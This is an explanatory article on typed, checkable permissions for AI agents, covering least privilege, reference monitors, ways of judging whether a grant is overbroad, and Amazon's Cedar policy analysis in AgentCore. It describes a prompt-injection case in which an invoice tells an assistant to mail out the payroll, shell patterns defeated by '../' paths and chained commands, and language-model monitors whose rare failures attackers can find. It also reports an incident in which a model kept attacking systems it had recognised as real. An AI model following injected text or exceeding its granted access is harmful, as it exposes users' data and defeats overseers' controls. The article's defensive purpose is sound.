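# Typed, checkable permissions for AI agents, and whether they catch overbroad grants

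## Permissions for AI agents: what is granted and what is checked

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are programs that read files, search the web, send email or run commands on a computer. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, often using tools many times without asking again. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, and on what. If a permission is written precisely enough for a program to parse, the program can both enforce it and check it before the agent starts, rejecting it if it makes no sense or allows too much. Checking whether it allows too much is the hard part, because the program needs something to compare the permission with.

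### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agentic computing by its loop: a model calls tools, over and over, on behalf of a human user. The model's own part in this is smaller than the word "agent" suggests. It produces text, and some of that text has the form of a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the sequence:

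1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, which declares its arguments and the type of each.
2. The model answers with the name of a tool and values for the arguments.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the model keeps asking for tools.

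The software that runs this loop is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the word for the core of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Between steps 2 and 3, the call exists as data but has had no effect yet, so a check on individual calls belongs there.

Tools on the list differ enormously in how much they let an agent do. Bolin prints the definition of a weather tool that takes a latitude and a longitude, which are hard to use for harm. The shell tool takes a command as a list of strings, plus a working directory and a time limit, and runs the command on the user's machine. Permission to use the weather tool therefore determines nearly everything the agent can do with it, whereas permission to use the shell leaves almost all of that open.

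### An invented example

For example, a user at a small firm might tell an AI assistant, "Read November's invoices and email the total to our accountant, Alice." The harness gives the assistant three tools: `read_file` and `delete_file`, which each take a path, and `send_email`, which takes a recipient and a text.

Whoever sets up the assistant could give it a narrow grant to read files in the folder `invoices/november` and send one message to Alice, or a broad grant to read all files and send messages to anyone. The broad grant is easier to write and will still work in December. On an ordinary day, the assistant makes the same calls under either grant as it opens the invoices, adds them up, and sends Alice the total. The grants differ only in which other calls they allow.

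Overly broad permissions persist because tasks still work with them, whereas a grant that is too narrow makes the task fail and someone complains. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the same problem with faults in the protection mechanism itself. Mistakes that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access.

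### Permission, grant, least privilege and ambient authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, and granting as authorizing. Agents need slightly fuller definitions. A permission is a statement that an agent may make certain calls on certain resources, for instance `read_file` on paths inside one folder. A grant is the act of giving an agent a permission, and also the whole set of requests that the agent may make as a result. Breadth is a property of that set rather than of the permission's wording, since two differently worded permissions can allow the same requests and a short permission can allow an enormous number of them.

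An instruction in the prompt is not a permission in this sense, because nothing outside the model enforces it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe an agent that books flights. The user can put credit card details into the conversation and tell the model to keep to a budget, but the budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. South and colleagues would instead authorize the agent to use particular booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

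The usual guide to how much to grant is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder state as a rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that the principle limits the damage from an accident or an error. They add that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The narrow invoice grant comes close to following the principle, while the broad one does not. To confirm this, however, a machine needs a standard for what the job requires, and one sentence about invoices gives it little to check against.

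An agent can often do many things that nobody meant to permit. Ambient authority is authority that a process can use on a resource just by naming it, without presenting a specific right. For example, a shell command that the harness starts under the user's account can open any file that the user can open. If the invoice assistant has a shell instead of `read_file`, it can reach the payroll even if no permission mentions payroll. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, endorses the advice to run unattended coding agents inside a container or other sandbox, and to keep home directories, cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that log their owner in to other machines) out of the agent's environment. This reduces the agent's ambient authority. Capability systems go further by requiring a specific token for every action.

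### Why the breadth of a grant matters

A broad grant can do harm because models sometimes make calls that a task doesn't need. One cause is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, page or tool result as if it were an instruction. For example, one of November's invoices could carry a line in small print telling the assistant to find the payroll file and mail it to an outside address. The assistant could take both steps under the broad grant but neither under the narrow one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. On this view, no mitigation removes the risk, and operators can only reduce its likelihood and impact. The grant sets an upper limit on the impact. Models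 can also cause harm without an attacker, by opening the wrong folder or picking the wrong Alice from the address book. In joint guidance issued in May and quoted by TinyFish, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

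Agents depend on instructions they find along the way, so the model cannot simply ignore them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is also outside text that should change what the model does. They give the example of an agent that is summarizing one issue in a software project, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarize both. The user may well want that. It differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at determining either.

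A narrow grant makes the assistant less dangerous but not safe. The line in small print could still get it to send Alice a wrong total or the full text of every invoice, because the grant allows both calls.

### The reference monitor

To enforce a grant, a program has to check every call against it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes such a program, called a reference monitor. The monitor uses a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations in the cells. The report requires that the monitor resist tampering, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

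These requirements are demanding, as Anderson shows with GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user's program. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

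The harness is the obvious place for an agent's monitor because it already handles the calls, but its checks do not cover every call. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool; tools from MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools to a model) have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The application usually sees these calls only after they have run, so the developer can decide beforehand whether to enable the tool, but the harness cannot refuse a particular search.

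Permissions can also be checked at the wrong level. One shell call can start a script that opens a thousand files, but a monitor in the harness receives only a single string. Christodorescu and colleagues raise the same difficulty for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, where a rule about permitted clicks would be close to meaningless. They point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, which checks the HTTP messages between the browser and the web server, where the agent's actions can be recognised.

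A second language model could act as the monitor, judging each call on its merits and catching things that nobody wrote a rule for. But Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor which correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time fails the other 1% of the time, and attackers have search methods for finding those failures. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the British agency gives similar advice. It recommends constraining the model's actions with deterministic safeguards, in addition to any attempt to keep malicious content away from the model.

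### Three questions about a permission

"Checking permissions" can mean checking any of three things, and a system can check one of them perfectly without checking the others.

A program can check whether a permission is well formed by comparing it with the schema. If somebody writes a permission to use `read_file` with a recipient, the program can reject it because `read_file` has no such argument. This check requires no information about invoices. The broad grant passes this check because both tools exist, and "all files" and "anyone" are legitimate values for a path and a recipient.

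A program can check whether a grant stays within a given standard. Suppose a firm has a rule that assistants may write only to staff and to the accountant. Let $G$ be the set of requests that the grant allows and $Y$ the set that the rule allows. The grant passes if $G \subseteq Y$. A grant to write to anyone fails, because it also allows messages to other people outside the firm. The program can detect this before any message goes to the wrong person. If the firm has no rule, there is no $Y$, and the program cannot determine whether the grant is too broad.

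Does this call fall under the grant? Here the program takes a single request $r$ and asks whether $r \in G$.

A program can answer the questions about form and about the standard with a static check, before the agent runs, because they involve only the permission, the schema and the rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that organisations write permission rules as code and verify them mathematically before deployment, so that a large number of individual grants does not add up to something nobody intended. The question about a particular call requires a runtime check, because the arguments do not exist until the model produces them. To enforce a limit such as "one message", the harness must also keep a record of what it has already sent.

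A static check may have to be repeated for each task, possibly just before the agent runs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with Android apps, whose developers choose permissions for a fixed purpose and whose code an analyst can read to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code, and its user states the task in a sentence. Their example is "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers manage projects). The narrow policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes. A static check can examine only the permission, because the agent's sequence of calls does not exist yet.

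Runtime checks are the visible ones, and it is easy to read too much into them. Here is how the two invoice grants treat five calls:

| Proposed call | Narrow grant | Broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice from November | allowed | allowed |
| Send the total to Alice | allowed | allowed |
| Read the payroll file | refused | allowed |
| Send a message to a stranger | refused | allowed |
| Delete an invoice | refused | refused |

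Suppose an injected instruction tells the assistant to delete the invoices. Neither grant includes `delete_file`, so the harness refuses under both and logs a failed attack. Someone who saw only the log could not tell which grant was in force. The refusal shows that one request lies outside $G$, but no number of refusals can show whether $G$ also contains requests outside $Y$. Anderson makes a similar point about "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to test it. If such a team fails, Anderson argues, one can state only that the security of the system is unknown.

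A permitted call can be more informative than a blocked one. If the log shows that the assistant read the payroll file, then the grant covered that file, and anyone who knows the task can see that the grant was too broad, but only after the assistant has read the file.

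## What makes a grant overbroad

To decide whether a grant is too broad, a program has to compare the requests the grant allows with a second set of requests, which a person has to choose. Several reasonable choices give different answers for the same grant.

### Containment and excess

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) represent a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one particular file. The set $G$ of requests that a grant allows is then a set of these pairs, although tools with more arguments need longer entries. For example, an entry for sending an email must include both the recipient and the text.

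One grant contains another, $G_1 \subseteq G_2$, if the second allows every request that the first allows. The excess of a grant over a yardstick $Y$ is everything that the grant allows and the yardstick does not:

$$G \setminus Y = \{\, r : r \in G \text{ and } r \notin Y \,\}$$

A grant is overbroad by that standard if the excess contains at least one request, that is, if $G \not\subseteq Y$.

A claim that a grant is overbroad is incomplete unless it states what the grant is measured against. Suppose the firm's shared drive holds 400 files, and the November folder holds 12 invoices. The broad grant lets the assistant read all 400 files, but the task needs only the 12 invoices, so the excess is 388 files. Now suppose the firm also has a ceiling that limits assistants to the accounts folder, which holds 150 files, including the invoices. Measured against that ceiling, the same grant has an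 excess of 250 files. If the ceiling covered the whole drive, the excess would be zero.

A grant can include files the task doesn't need and also omit files it does need. If someone copies October's grant for use in November and forgets to change the folder, the assistant gets access to October's 15 invoices and none of the 12 it needs. A check for excess will find the 15 extra files but not the 12 missing ones, which the user will learn about when the assistant fails to produce a total.

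The size of the excess is a poor guide to the danger. If one of the 388 files is the payroll and the rest are old newsletters, removing the payroll from the grant removes nearly all the risk but leaves the count at 387. Emails have no useful count because their text can be anything, though a checker can still show that the excess is not empty by producing one message in it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting operations by assigning 1 to reading, 3 to writing, and 9 to changing settings or other people's rights. Their weights deliberately leave out confidentiality, which they handle with separate labels, so reading the payroll has the same weight as reading a newsletter. They call the resulting score an administrative signal and do not claim that it estimates loss.

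In their running example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, using an ordinary credential, an older type of access token. The token gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every project the user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one project, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that project. The excess is the other 38 or so tools, plus the same two tools on every other project.

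### Six yardsticks

People who call a grant too broad may mean any of six things. To test each meaning on the invoice example, we keep the ceiling of 150 files and add the earlier rule that assistants may write only to staff and the accountant. We also assume that someone last approved a grant in October, for October's folder and one message to Alice.

| A grant is too broad if it... | What the checker needs besides the grant | Broad invoice grant | Narrow invoice grant |
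|---|---|---|---|
| allows everything of a kind | the schema | too broad | passes |
| exceeds a ceiling | the firm's rules on files and recipients | too broad | passes |
| contains a forbidden combination | a list of combinations, and labels on tools and data | too broad | too broad |
| is wider than the last approved version | October's grant | too broad | too broad |
| is wider than the task needs | a list of what the task needs | too broad | passes |
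| is wider than the user meant | the user's meaning | too broad | probably passes |

The broad grant fails on every row, so it is a useful first example but can't show how the standards differ. The narrow grant can, because its result depends on which standard is applied.

Checking whether a grant allows everything of a kind is crude but easy, because nobody has to write anything beyond the schema. It catches a forgotten wildcard, and the tools for Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, include a check of this type. But an overbroad grant can easily pass by accident. A grant to read every file except one newsletter passes because it no longer allows everything, though it still covers 387 files the task doesn't need, down from 388.

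The narrow grant contains a combination forbidden by the Agents Rule of Two, which Parkinson and colleagues adopt. Under this rule, one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. The invoices are untrusted because suppliers wrote them, they are also confidential, and Alice works outside the firm. Even the smallest grant that can do the job therefore has all three properties. The firm could require a person to approve the message. It could instead decide that mail to its own accountant does not count as an outside channel, but the verdict would then depend on a label that somebody chose.

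A rule about combinations also has a different logical form from a ceiling. Suppose the firm accepts a grant to read the payroll, and accepts a separate grant to write to strangers, but rejects the two together. Any single set $Y$ that passes both grants has both requests in it, and so it also passes the grant that joins them. The firm has to supply a list of forbidden sets instead, and the checker looks for any of them inside the grant. (Parkinson and colleagues reserve the word "ceiling" for such lists and call an owner's outer limit an "envelope".)

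Comparing a grant with the last approved version detects change, which is only loosely related to breadth. October's grant did not cover November's folder, so the checker reports twelve new files and a person has to approve them. If someone had approved the broad grant in October, it would pass in November and every month after.

More than one set of permissions may be enough for a task. If the bookkeeper keeps a file with each month's total, the assistant could read either that file or the twelve invoices, and a grant for all thirteen is broader than either option requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents choose among tools, gives each tool a privilege level from 0 to 4. It defines the right set of tools as the one with the lowest maximum level among those that can do the job within the agent's instructions. If several sets tie, the right one has the fewest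 tools. This convention is workable, but it depends on levels that someone had to assign.

What a task needs can also differ from what the user meant to allow. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) counts an action as over-privileged for a given request if the request does not authorise it, or if the task would succeed without it. If the user had added "but don't open the invoice from the law firm", opening it would be necessary for the total but against her instructions. She might also be happy for the assistant to look at October's invoices for comparison, although the task doesn't require them. And by "November's invoices" she could have meant the ones dated in November or the ones that arrived in November. The way the folder is organised determines which ones the assistant gets, though nobody asked her which she meant.

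A program can decide every row but the last if it has the texts in the table's second column. Some of these texts are more likely to be available than others. A firm can write schemas, ceilings, lists of combinations and old grants once, because they serve many tasks, but someone has to write a new list of needs for each task. The user's meaning is not a text, so a checker can only use a written substitute for it.

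Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, make a similar distinction between structural and semantic properties. Their review sets seven requirements for agent authorization and considers how far each can be formalised. One requirement, that no agent may pass on more authority than it received, is containment between two grants, and they think even a type system could enforce it. Two others can be only partly checked. A program can check that a written delegation exists and that its credentials expire, but not whether the delegation "faithfully represents human intent" or whether the expiry matches the end of the task. They write that checking these would first require connecting natural language to a formal semantics. They also point out that a single call can pass every type check and still violate the purpose of the task, for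 example an email whose text includes customer data from a different job.

### Why need has to be written down

The following argument suggests that even a better checker could not do without the list of needs. No single source sets out the argument in these steps, but much of its material comes from the definitions in *SkillScope* and the review by Surapani and colleagues.

1. A checker is a program whose verdict depends only on its inputs, which are the grant and the formal texts that someone supplies with it.
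2. Two tasks can come with the same grant and the same formal texts, and yet need different things.
3. The grant can then be wider than one task needs and exactly right for the other.
4. Since the inputs are identical, the checker returns the same verdict for both tasks, and it is wrong about one of them.
5. So a checker can be right about need in both cases only if its inputs differ, which means that someone has written down, in a form the program can use, something about what each task needs.

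Suppose a grant lets an agent read all 400 files on a drive and send one message to Alice. One user wants November's total, which requires only 12 of the files, so the grant covers 388 more than the task needs. Another user wants to send Alice a one-line description of every file, so the grant covers no extra files. The schema, the ceiling and October's grant are the same in both cases.

No checker can distinguish two cases that give it the same inputs. A richer policy language or a faster solver only lets it work out more from those inputs.

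The argument depends mainly on the premise that the same permissions can be right for one task and wrong for another, and examples are easy to find. Wu and colleagues describe a package that helps an agent analyse software projects. One user asks for an analysis that includes details of the host machine, and wants the report sent to a configured address. Another asks only for a local summary of risky changes. In both cases, the package has the agent collect local files and send off the report. The first user asked for this, but it goes well beyond the second user's request. In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, a read-only token is right for summarising issues but can't be used to repair a build, which is the user's next task.

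A checker can still find some overbroad grants without knowing the task. If a ceiling covers the needs of every legitimate task, anything a grant allows beyond it is excess for all of them, and the checker can report it. In the invoice example, a ceiling of 150 files lets the checker report 250 of the 388 excess files. Some assistant may need the other 138 for some task, but this one does not need them for November's total. If the ceiling does cover every legitimate task, the check raises no false alarms, but passing it does not show that the grant fits the task.

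One objection, made in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), is that the task can also be an input. Companies settled for giving people permissions by role because nobody could adjust an employee's rights for every task. But an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the work. Several systems already attempt something like this. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) mentions MiniScope, which enforces authority scoped to the task, and Conseca, which generates a policy for each task.

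Adding the sentence about invoices to the inputs does let the program distinguish the two tasks. But the sentence is machine-readable only in the sense that a program can load it. It does not list the twelve files, so some further step, often a language model, has to turn it into a set of requests $N'$. The checker then compares the grant with $N'$ rather than with the real need $N$. If that step wrongly puts the payroll into $N'$, the checker will pass a grant that includes the payroll. Its proof that $G \subseteq N'$ will still be valid, because the error is in how $N'$ was derived.

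Parkinson and colleagues accept that estimates of a task's authority can be too narrow or too broad. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model asking for authority also writes the policy that governs it, a manipulated prompt can cause the authorization step itself to grant wider authority.

Moving the error is still useful. A person can read a list of thirteen files and notice that one of them is the payroll, which is much harder to notice in a permission for "all files". Developers can also test a derivation on tasks whose needs they already know and measure how often it goes wrong.

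### How common excess is

Wu and colleagues made the largest measurement for agents, which covers skills. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for doing some type of job. One example tracks hours of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect identifiers and command history from the user's machine.

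Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and packages that were no longer available. Their system, SkillScope, looks for excess in several steps:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts.
2. A language model marks actions that do not clearly fit the skill's declared purpose.
3. A model writes user requests that ought to lead the agent to a marked action.
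4. The system runs each request twice in a sandbox, once with the action and once without it.
5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the agent still did the job in the run without it.

The system confirms an action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the job did not need it. It marked suspect actions in 8,328 skills and confirmed at least one in 6,590, or just under 10% of the total. The confirmed actions came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from scripts in 1,498, with some overlap. Of the 16,743 requests the system generated, 7,033 (42%) triggered an excess action. This rate does not measure the risk in ordinary use, because the system wrote the requests to reach suspect actions.

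Two checks of the system's accuracy leave the 10% figure uncertain. On 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, the system found 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 clean ones. In a later audit of 300 skills it had flagged in the marketplaces, human reviewers agreed about 94% of the time, after weighting. These results are hard to reconcile, because wrongly flagging 6% of the marketplaces' clean skills would have produced about 3,700 false alarms, more than half of everything the system found. Perhaps the clean skills in the labelled set were unusually difficult, since Wu and colleagues chose them to cover different sources, categories and types of operation, or perhaps the later audit was lenient. The true share could plausibly be some way below 10%, but it would still amount to thousands of skills.

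SkillScope examines what skills make agents do, so its figure covers only the excess access that agents use. A skill that reads only the twelve invoices counts as clean even if the agent holds a grant for the whole drive. Most of the excess in a broad grant goes unused, so the figure doesn't include it.

Unused excess permissions have been measured in older kinds of software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. The cloud figure compares permissions with past use. This is convenient because the log already exists as a formal record, but past use does not measure need. After one run in November, the invoice assistant has read 12 of its 400 files, or 3%, and in December it will need files that do not appear in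 that log.

Agents also use more access than they need, so a grant based on their logs can be too broad as well as too narrow. Li and colleagues gave ten models, current in spring 2026, a total of 1,543 requests, each with a skill to follow and a full list of tools. Depending on the model, between 44% and 61% of the selections included a tool outside the reference set. The benchmark makes restraint difficult. The models did not see the privilege levels, nobody told them to prefer narrow tools, and Li and colleagues deliberately gave the broader tools fewer arguments to fill in. The scoring is also strict, since any tool outside the reference set counts as over-privilege, apparently even a harmless alternative at the same level. However, real assistants work under similar conditions, and if an agent uses tools it doesn't need, trimming its grant to match its log would leave those tools in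 the grant.

### Written and effective authority

Everything so far concerns the grant as someone wrote it. What an agent can actually do may be more. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations on resources that it can cause the system to perform at a given time, whether directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. Call this set $E$. To be sure that the agent stays within a yardstick, one needs both halves of

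$$E \subseteq G \subseteq Y$$

and a static check of the permission establishes only $G \subseteq Y$. Suppose that `read_file` runs on a server that can open all 400 files, and that the harness limits the assistant to 12 of them. If the assistant can also contact that server by some route that bypasses the harness, the narrow grant is still narrow on paper, and $E$ contains the payroll.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where the written and effective limits differed. The company tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems, using practice environments, some of them from an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed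 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The written limit here was a sentence in a prompt, but a permission in any formal language could also fail to match the machines' actual access. A checker that compared "no internet access" with a ceiling that forbids internet access would have correctly passed it, even though the machines were connected. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company knew of the misconfiguration until the review in July. The six runs include only those in which a model used the connection to get into someone's systems.

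The false statement may have made matters worse. The models had read that they could reach nothing real, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed their behaviour. The false statement doesn't fully explain what happened, though, because one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it published.

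Formal models of agent permissions tend to set this problem aside. Parkinson and colleagues state that credentials and channels missing from the declared deployment are outside their threat model, so their guarantees hold only if the declaration is complete. A better permission language would not make the declaration complete. One measure that Anthropic says could have prevented the incidents is carefully validating every path to the internet before an evaluation begins, which means testing the machines themselves.

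## Permissions written in a policy language with a schema

A text pattern is the simplest way to write a permission that a program can enforce. Coding agents that run shell commands commonly let the user list patterns to allow and deny. South and colleagues note that permissions for web agents are often as simple, with a list of addresses that the agent may or may not visit.

### Patterns over command strings

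Suppose the invoice assistant has a shell, and the user allows `cat invoices/november/*`, where `cat` prints a file and the star stands for any text. The pattern matches commands that do more than read the November invoices, which is all most people would take it to permit. For example, it matches `cat invoices/november/../../payroll.csv`, which prints the payroll because each pair of dots moves up one folder. It also matches `cat invoices/november/a.txt; rm -r invoices`, because the star covers the semicolon and the second command after it. Patterns that deny commands can match too little. A ban on `rm *` does not stop `find invoices -delete`, which removes the same files. A harness can close some of these gaps by splitting a command into its parts before matching, but there are a great many ways to write the same action in a shell.

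A program can check whether one pattern matches every string that another matches. That check covers only the strings, though, and doesn't establish which files either pattern lets the agent read.

A schema lets a rule refer to a tool's individual arguments. If the schema declares that `send_email` takes a recipient and a text, a rule can restrict the recipient without having to find it inside a command. This helps less with a shell tool, because its schema declares little more than a text command. A rule for the shell is therefore still a text pattern, whatever policy language it is written in.

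### A schema made from tool descriptions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses its policy language Cedar to control agents in a product called Bedrock AgentCore. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools and blocks every call that no policy allows. The email half of the narrow invoice grant would look roughly like this:

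```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.recipient == "alice@example.com"
};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets hold the scope, which can limit who is asking, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. The condition comes last. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives the rule for combining policies: Cedar allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit and no forbid. The order of the policies makes no difference. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls, so every evaluation ends quickly, but a limit such as "one message" needs something else. (AgentCore also accepts a second language, Dogwood, for rules about what has already happened in a session.)

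AgentCore generates the schema from the descriptions that the tools publish over MCP, so the administrator does not have to write it. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become fields of `context.input`. Types in the tool's description become Cedar types, such as `String` for a string and `Long` for an integer. The resource is always the gateway, and policies cannot define new entity types.

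That last restriction weakens the other half of the invoice grant. Cedar can represent folders and their contents as a hierarchy, so a policy can refer to everything in a folder. In AgentCore, however, a file exists only as the text in a `path` argument. To confine the assistant to one folder, the administrator has to write a condition such as `context.input.path like "invoices/november/*"`. Since `like` compares text, the path with the dots gets through, just as it did with the shell. The administrator could rely on the tool to refuse such paths, or list the twelve paths exactly.

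### What the schema check catches

Cedar's validator compares a policy with the schema before the policy takes effect. It rejects a policy that names an unknown tool, refers to an argument the tool doesn't have, or compares a recipient with a number. AWS's *Policy create and update* shows the first case, where an administrator tries to permit `nonExistentTool` and gets an error because no connected gateway defines that action.

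Some of these typing errors would make a grant broader. Under Torlak's definition, a request satisfies a policy only if the condition evaluates to true, and an error does not count as true. A permit with an error therefore allows nothing, which is safe, but a forbid with an error forbids nothing. Suppose the firm lets the assistant write to anyone except a competitor, and whoever writes the exception misspells the argument as `recipent`. Without validation, every evaluation of the forbid would end in an error, and the assistant could write to the competitor. The validator finds the mistake because the schema has no such argument. It needs no ceiling or list of needs, since the policy itself contains the restriction that would have failed.

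Type checking doesn't establish whether an argument is true. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may apply a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the list of product types includes limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and the product types. AWS points out that the gateway will reject forbidden values no matter what the model produces, but if the model leaves "limited_edition" off the list for an order that contains limited editions, the exception doesn't apply, and the call is both well typed and permitted. The omission would do harm if the tool looks up the order and discounts all of it, but not if it discounts only the products on the list.

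### Policies as formulas

To determine how much a policy allows, AWS's tools translate it into logic and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a formula true and produces such values if they exist. For a request $r$, let $P_i(r)$ mean that $r$ satisfies the $i$-th permit, and $F_j(r)$ that it satisfies the $j$-th forbid. The policies together allow $r$ exactly when

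$$A(r) = \bigl(P_1(r) \lor \dots \lor P_m(r)\bigr) \land \lnot \bigl(F_1(r) \lor \dots \lor F_n(r)\bigr)$$

and the grant $G$ is the set of all requests for which $A(r)$ is true. Each question about the grant becomes a search for one request:

| Question | The solver searches for a request with | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Do the policies allow anything? | $A(r)$ | they deny everything |
| Do they deny anything? | $\lnot A(r)$ | they allow everything |
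| Does the new version allow more than the old? | $A_{new}(r) \land \lnot A_{old}(r)$ | it allows nothing new |

Torlak works through the first question for an imaginary course website. Its policy lets every user take level "100" courses in the category "CS". The translation produces a formula with an unknown course, which must have "CS" among the categories above it and "100" as its level. The solver finds values that fit, so the policy allows something, and the tool turns those values into a concrete request in which a user called Alice takes a course called "Lean 101".

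The solver's raw answer also contained a category that belonged to itself, which Cedar does not allow. The formula ruled out such loops only for "CS", the category in the policy, because a rule covering every possible category can make the solver run out of time or stop without an answer. SymCert, Torlak's framework, repairs the remaining loops before showing the example.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* claims that the method is sound, meaning that any property it confirms holds for every possible request, and complete, meaning that for any violation it reports, there is a real request that shows it. Torlak proved both claims for five analyses from an AWS service using Lean, a programming language in which one can also write mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. On eight example applications, Torlak's demonstration tool built each formula in under 20 milliseconds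 and solved it in under 40, and it found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

### What AgentCore rejects

When an administrator adds a policy, AgentCore can analyse it together with all the policies already in force. AWS gives an example of each type of error AgentCore looks for. In one, a policy allows refunds only for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, so it allows none; its author meant "or". In another, a permit allows gold customers refunds under \$100, while a forbid blocks refunds under \$500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid overrides the permit, so the permit never has any effect.

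The example of an overbroad policy permits bulk discounts if the quantity is at least 100, the quantity is below 100, or the customer is platinum. Every integer satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the solver finds no request that the policy denies, and AgentCore flags it. The same fault could be split across two policies, one for quantities of at least 100 and another for quantities below 100, neither of which allows everything by itself. The analysis should also find this fault because it covers the whole set of policies.

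An administrator chooses between two validation modes. The default, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, rejects the policy if either the schema check or the solver finds a problem. The other, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, accepts any policy that passes the schema check. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the solver runs in this second mode. According to the guide, only the schema check runs, but according to the *CreatePolicy* reference page, the solver's analysis still runs and doesn't block anything. Either way, the policy for "at least 100 or below 100" takes effect. On the reference page, AWS recommends the default for policies in production.

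The second, lenient mode has legitimate uses. A firm may well want its agent to be able to make any call to a weather tool. A permission for this allows everything by design, and the default mode presumably rejects it. The administrator then has to ignore the findings for that policy or add a condition that makes no practical difference. AWS uses the lenient mode in an example about trying out a content filter, though there the gateway only logs what the filter would have done.

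### A test with "at least 1"

AWS does not discuss replacing the flagged discount policy's condition with `context.input.orderQuantity >= 1`, but Cedar's semantics and the documentation determine what should happen.

1. The tool declares the quantity as an integer, so its type in the schema is `Long`. A `Long` can be zero or negative, and the mapping that AWS documents has no place for a lower bound.
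2. The policy compares a number with a number, so it passes the schema check.
3. To decide whether the policy allows everything, the solver searches for a request that it denies. An order for 0 items is such a request.
4. The policy therefore does not allow everything, and a complete analysis cannot report that it does.
5. The condition is not impossible, and if there are no other policies, nothing conflicts with it. There is no finding, and the default mode accepts the policy.

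Real orders have a quantity of at least 1, so the policy allows every order a customer could place and is as broad in practice as a permit with no condition. This is a deduction that has not been tested on the live service, and Amazon could add a check that catches the problem. The solver's answer is correct, but its input doesn't include the fact that quantities start at 1. JSON Schema, the format in which MCP tools declare their arguments, lets a tool state a minimum, but Cedar's integer type cannot express one.

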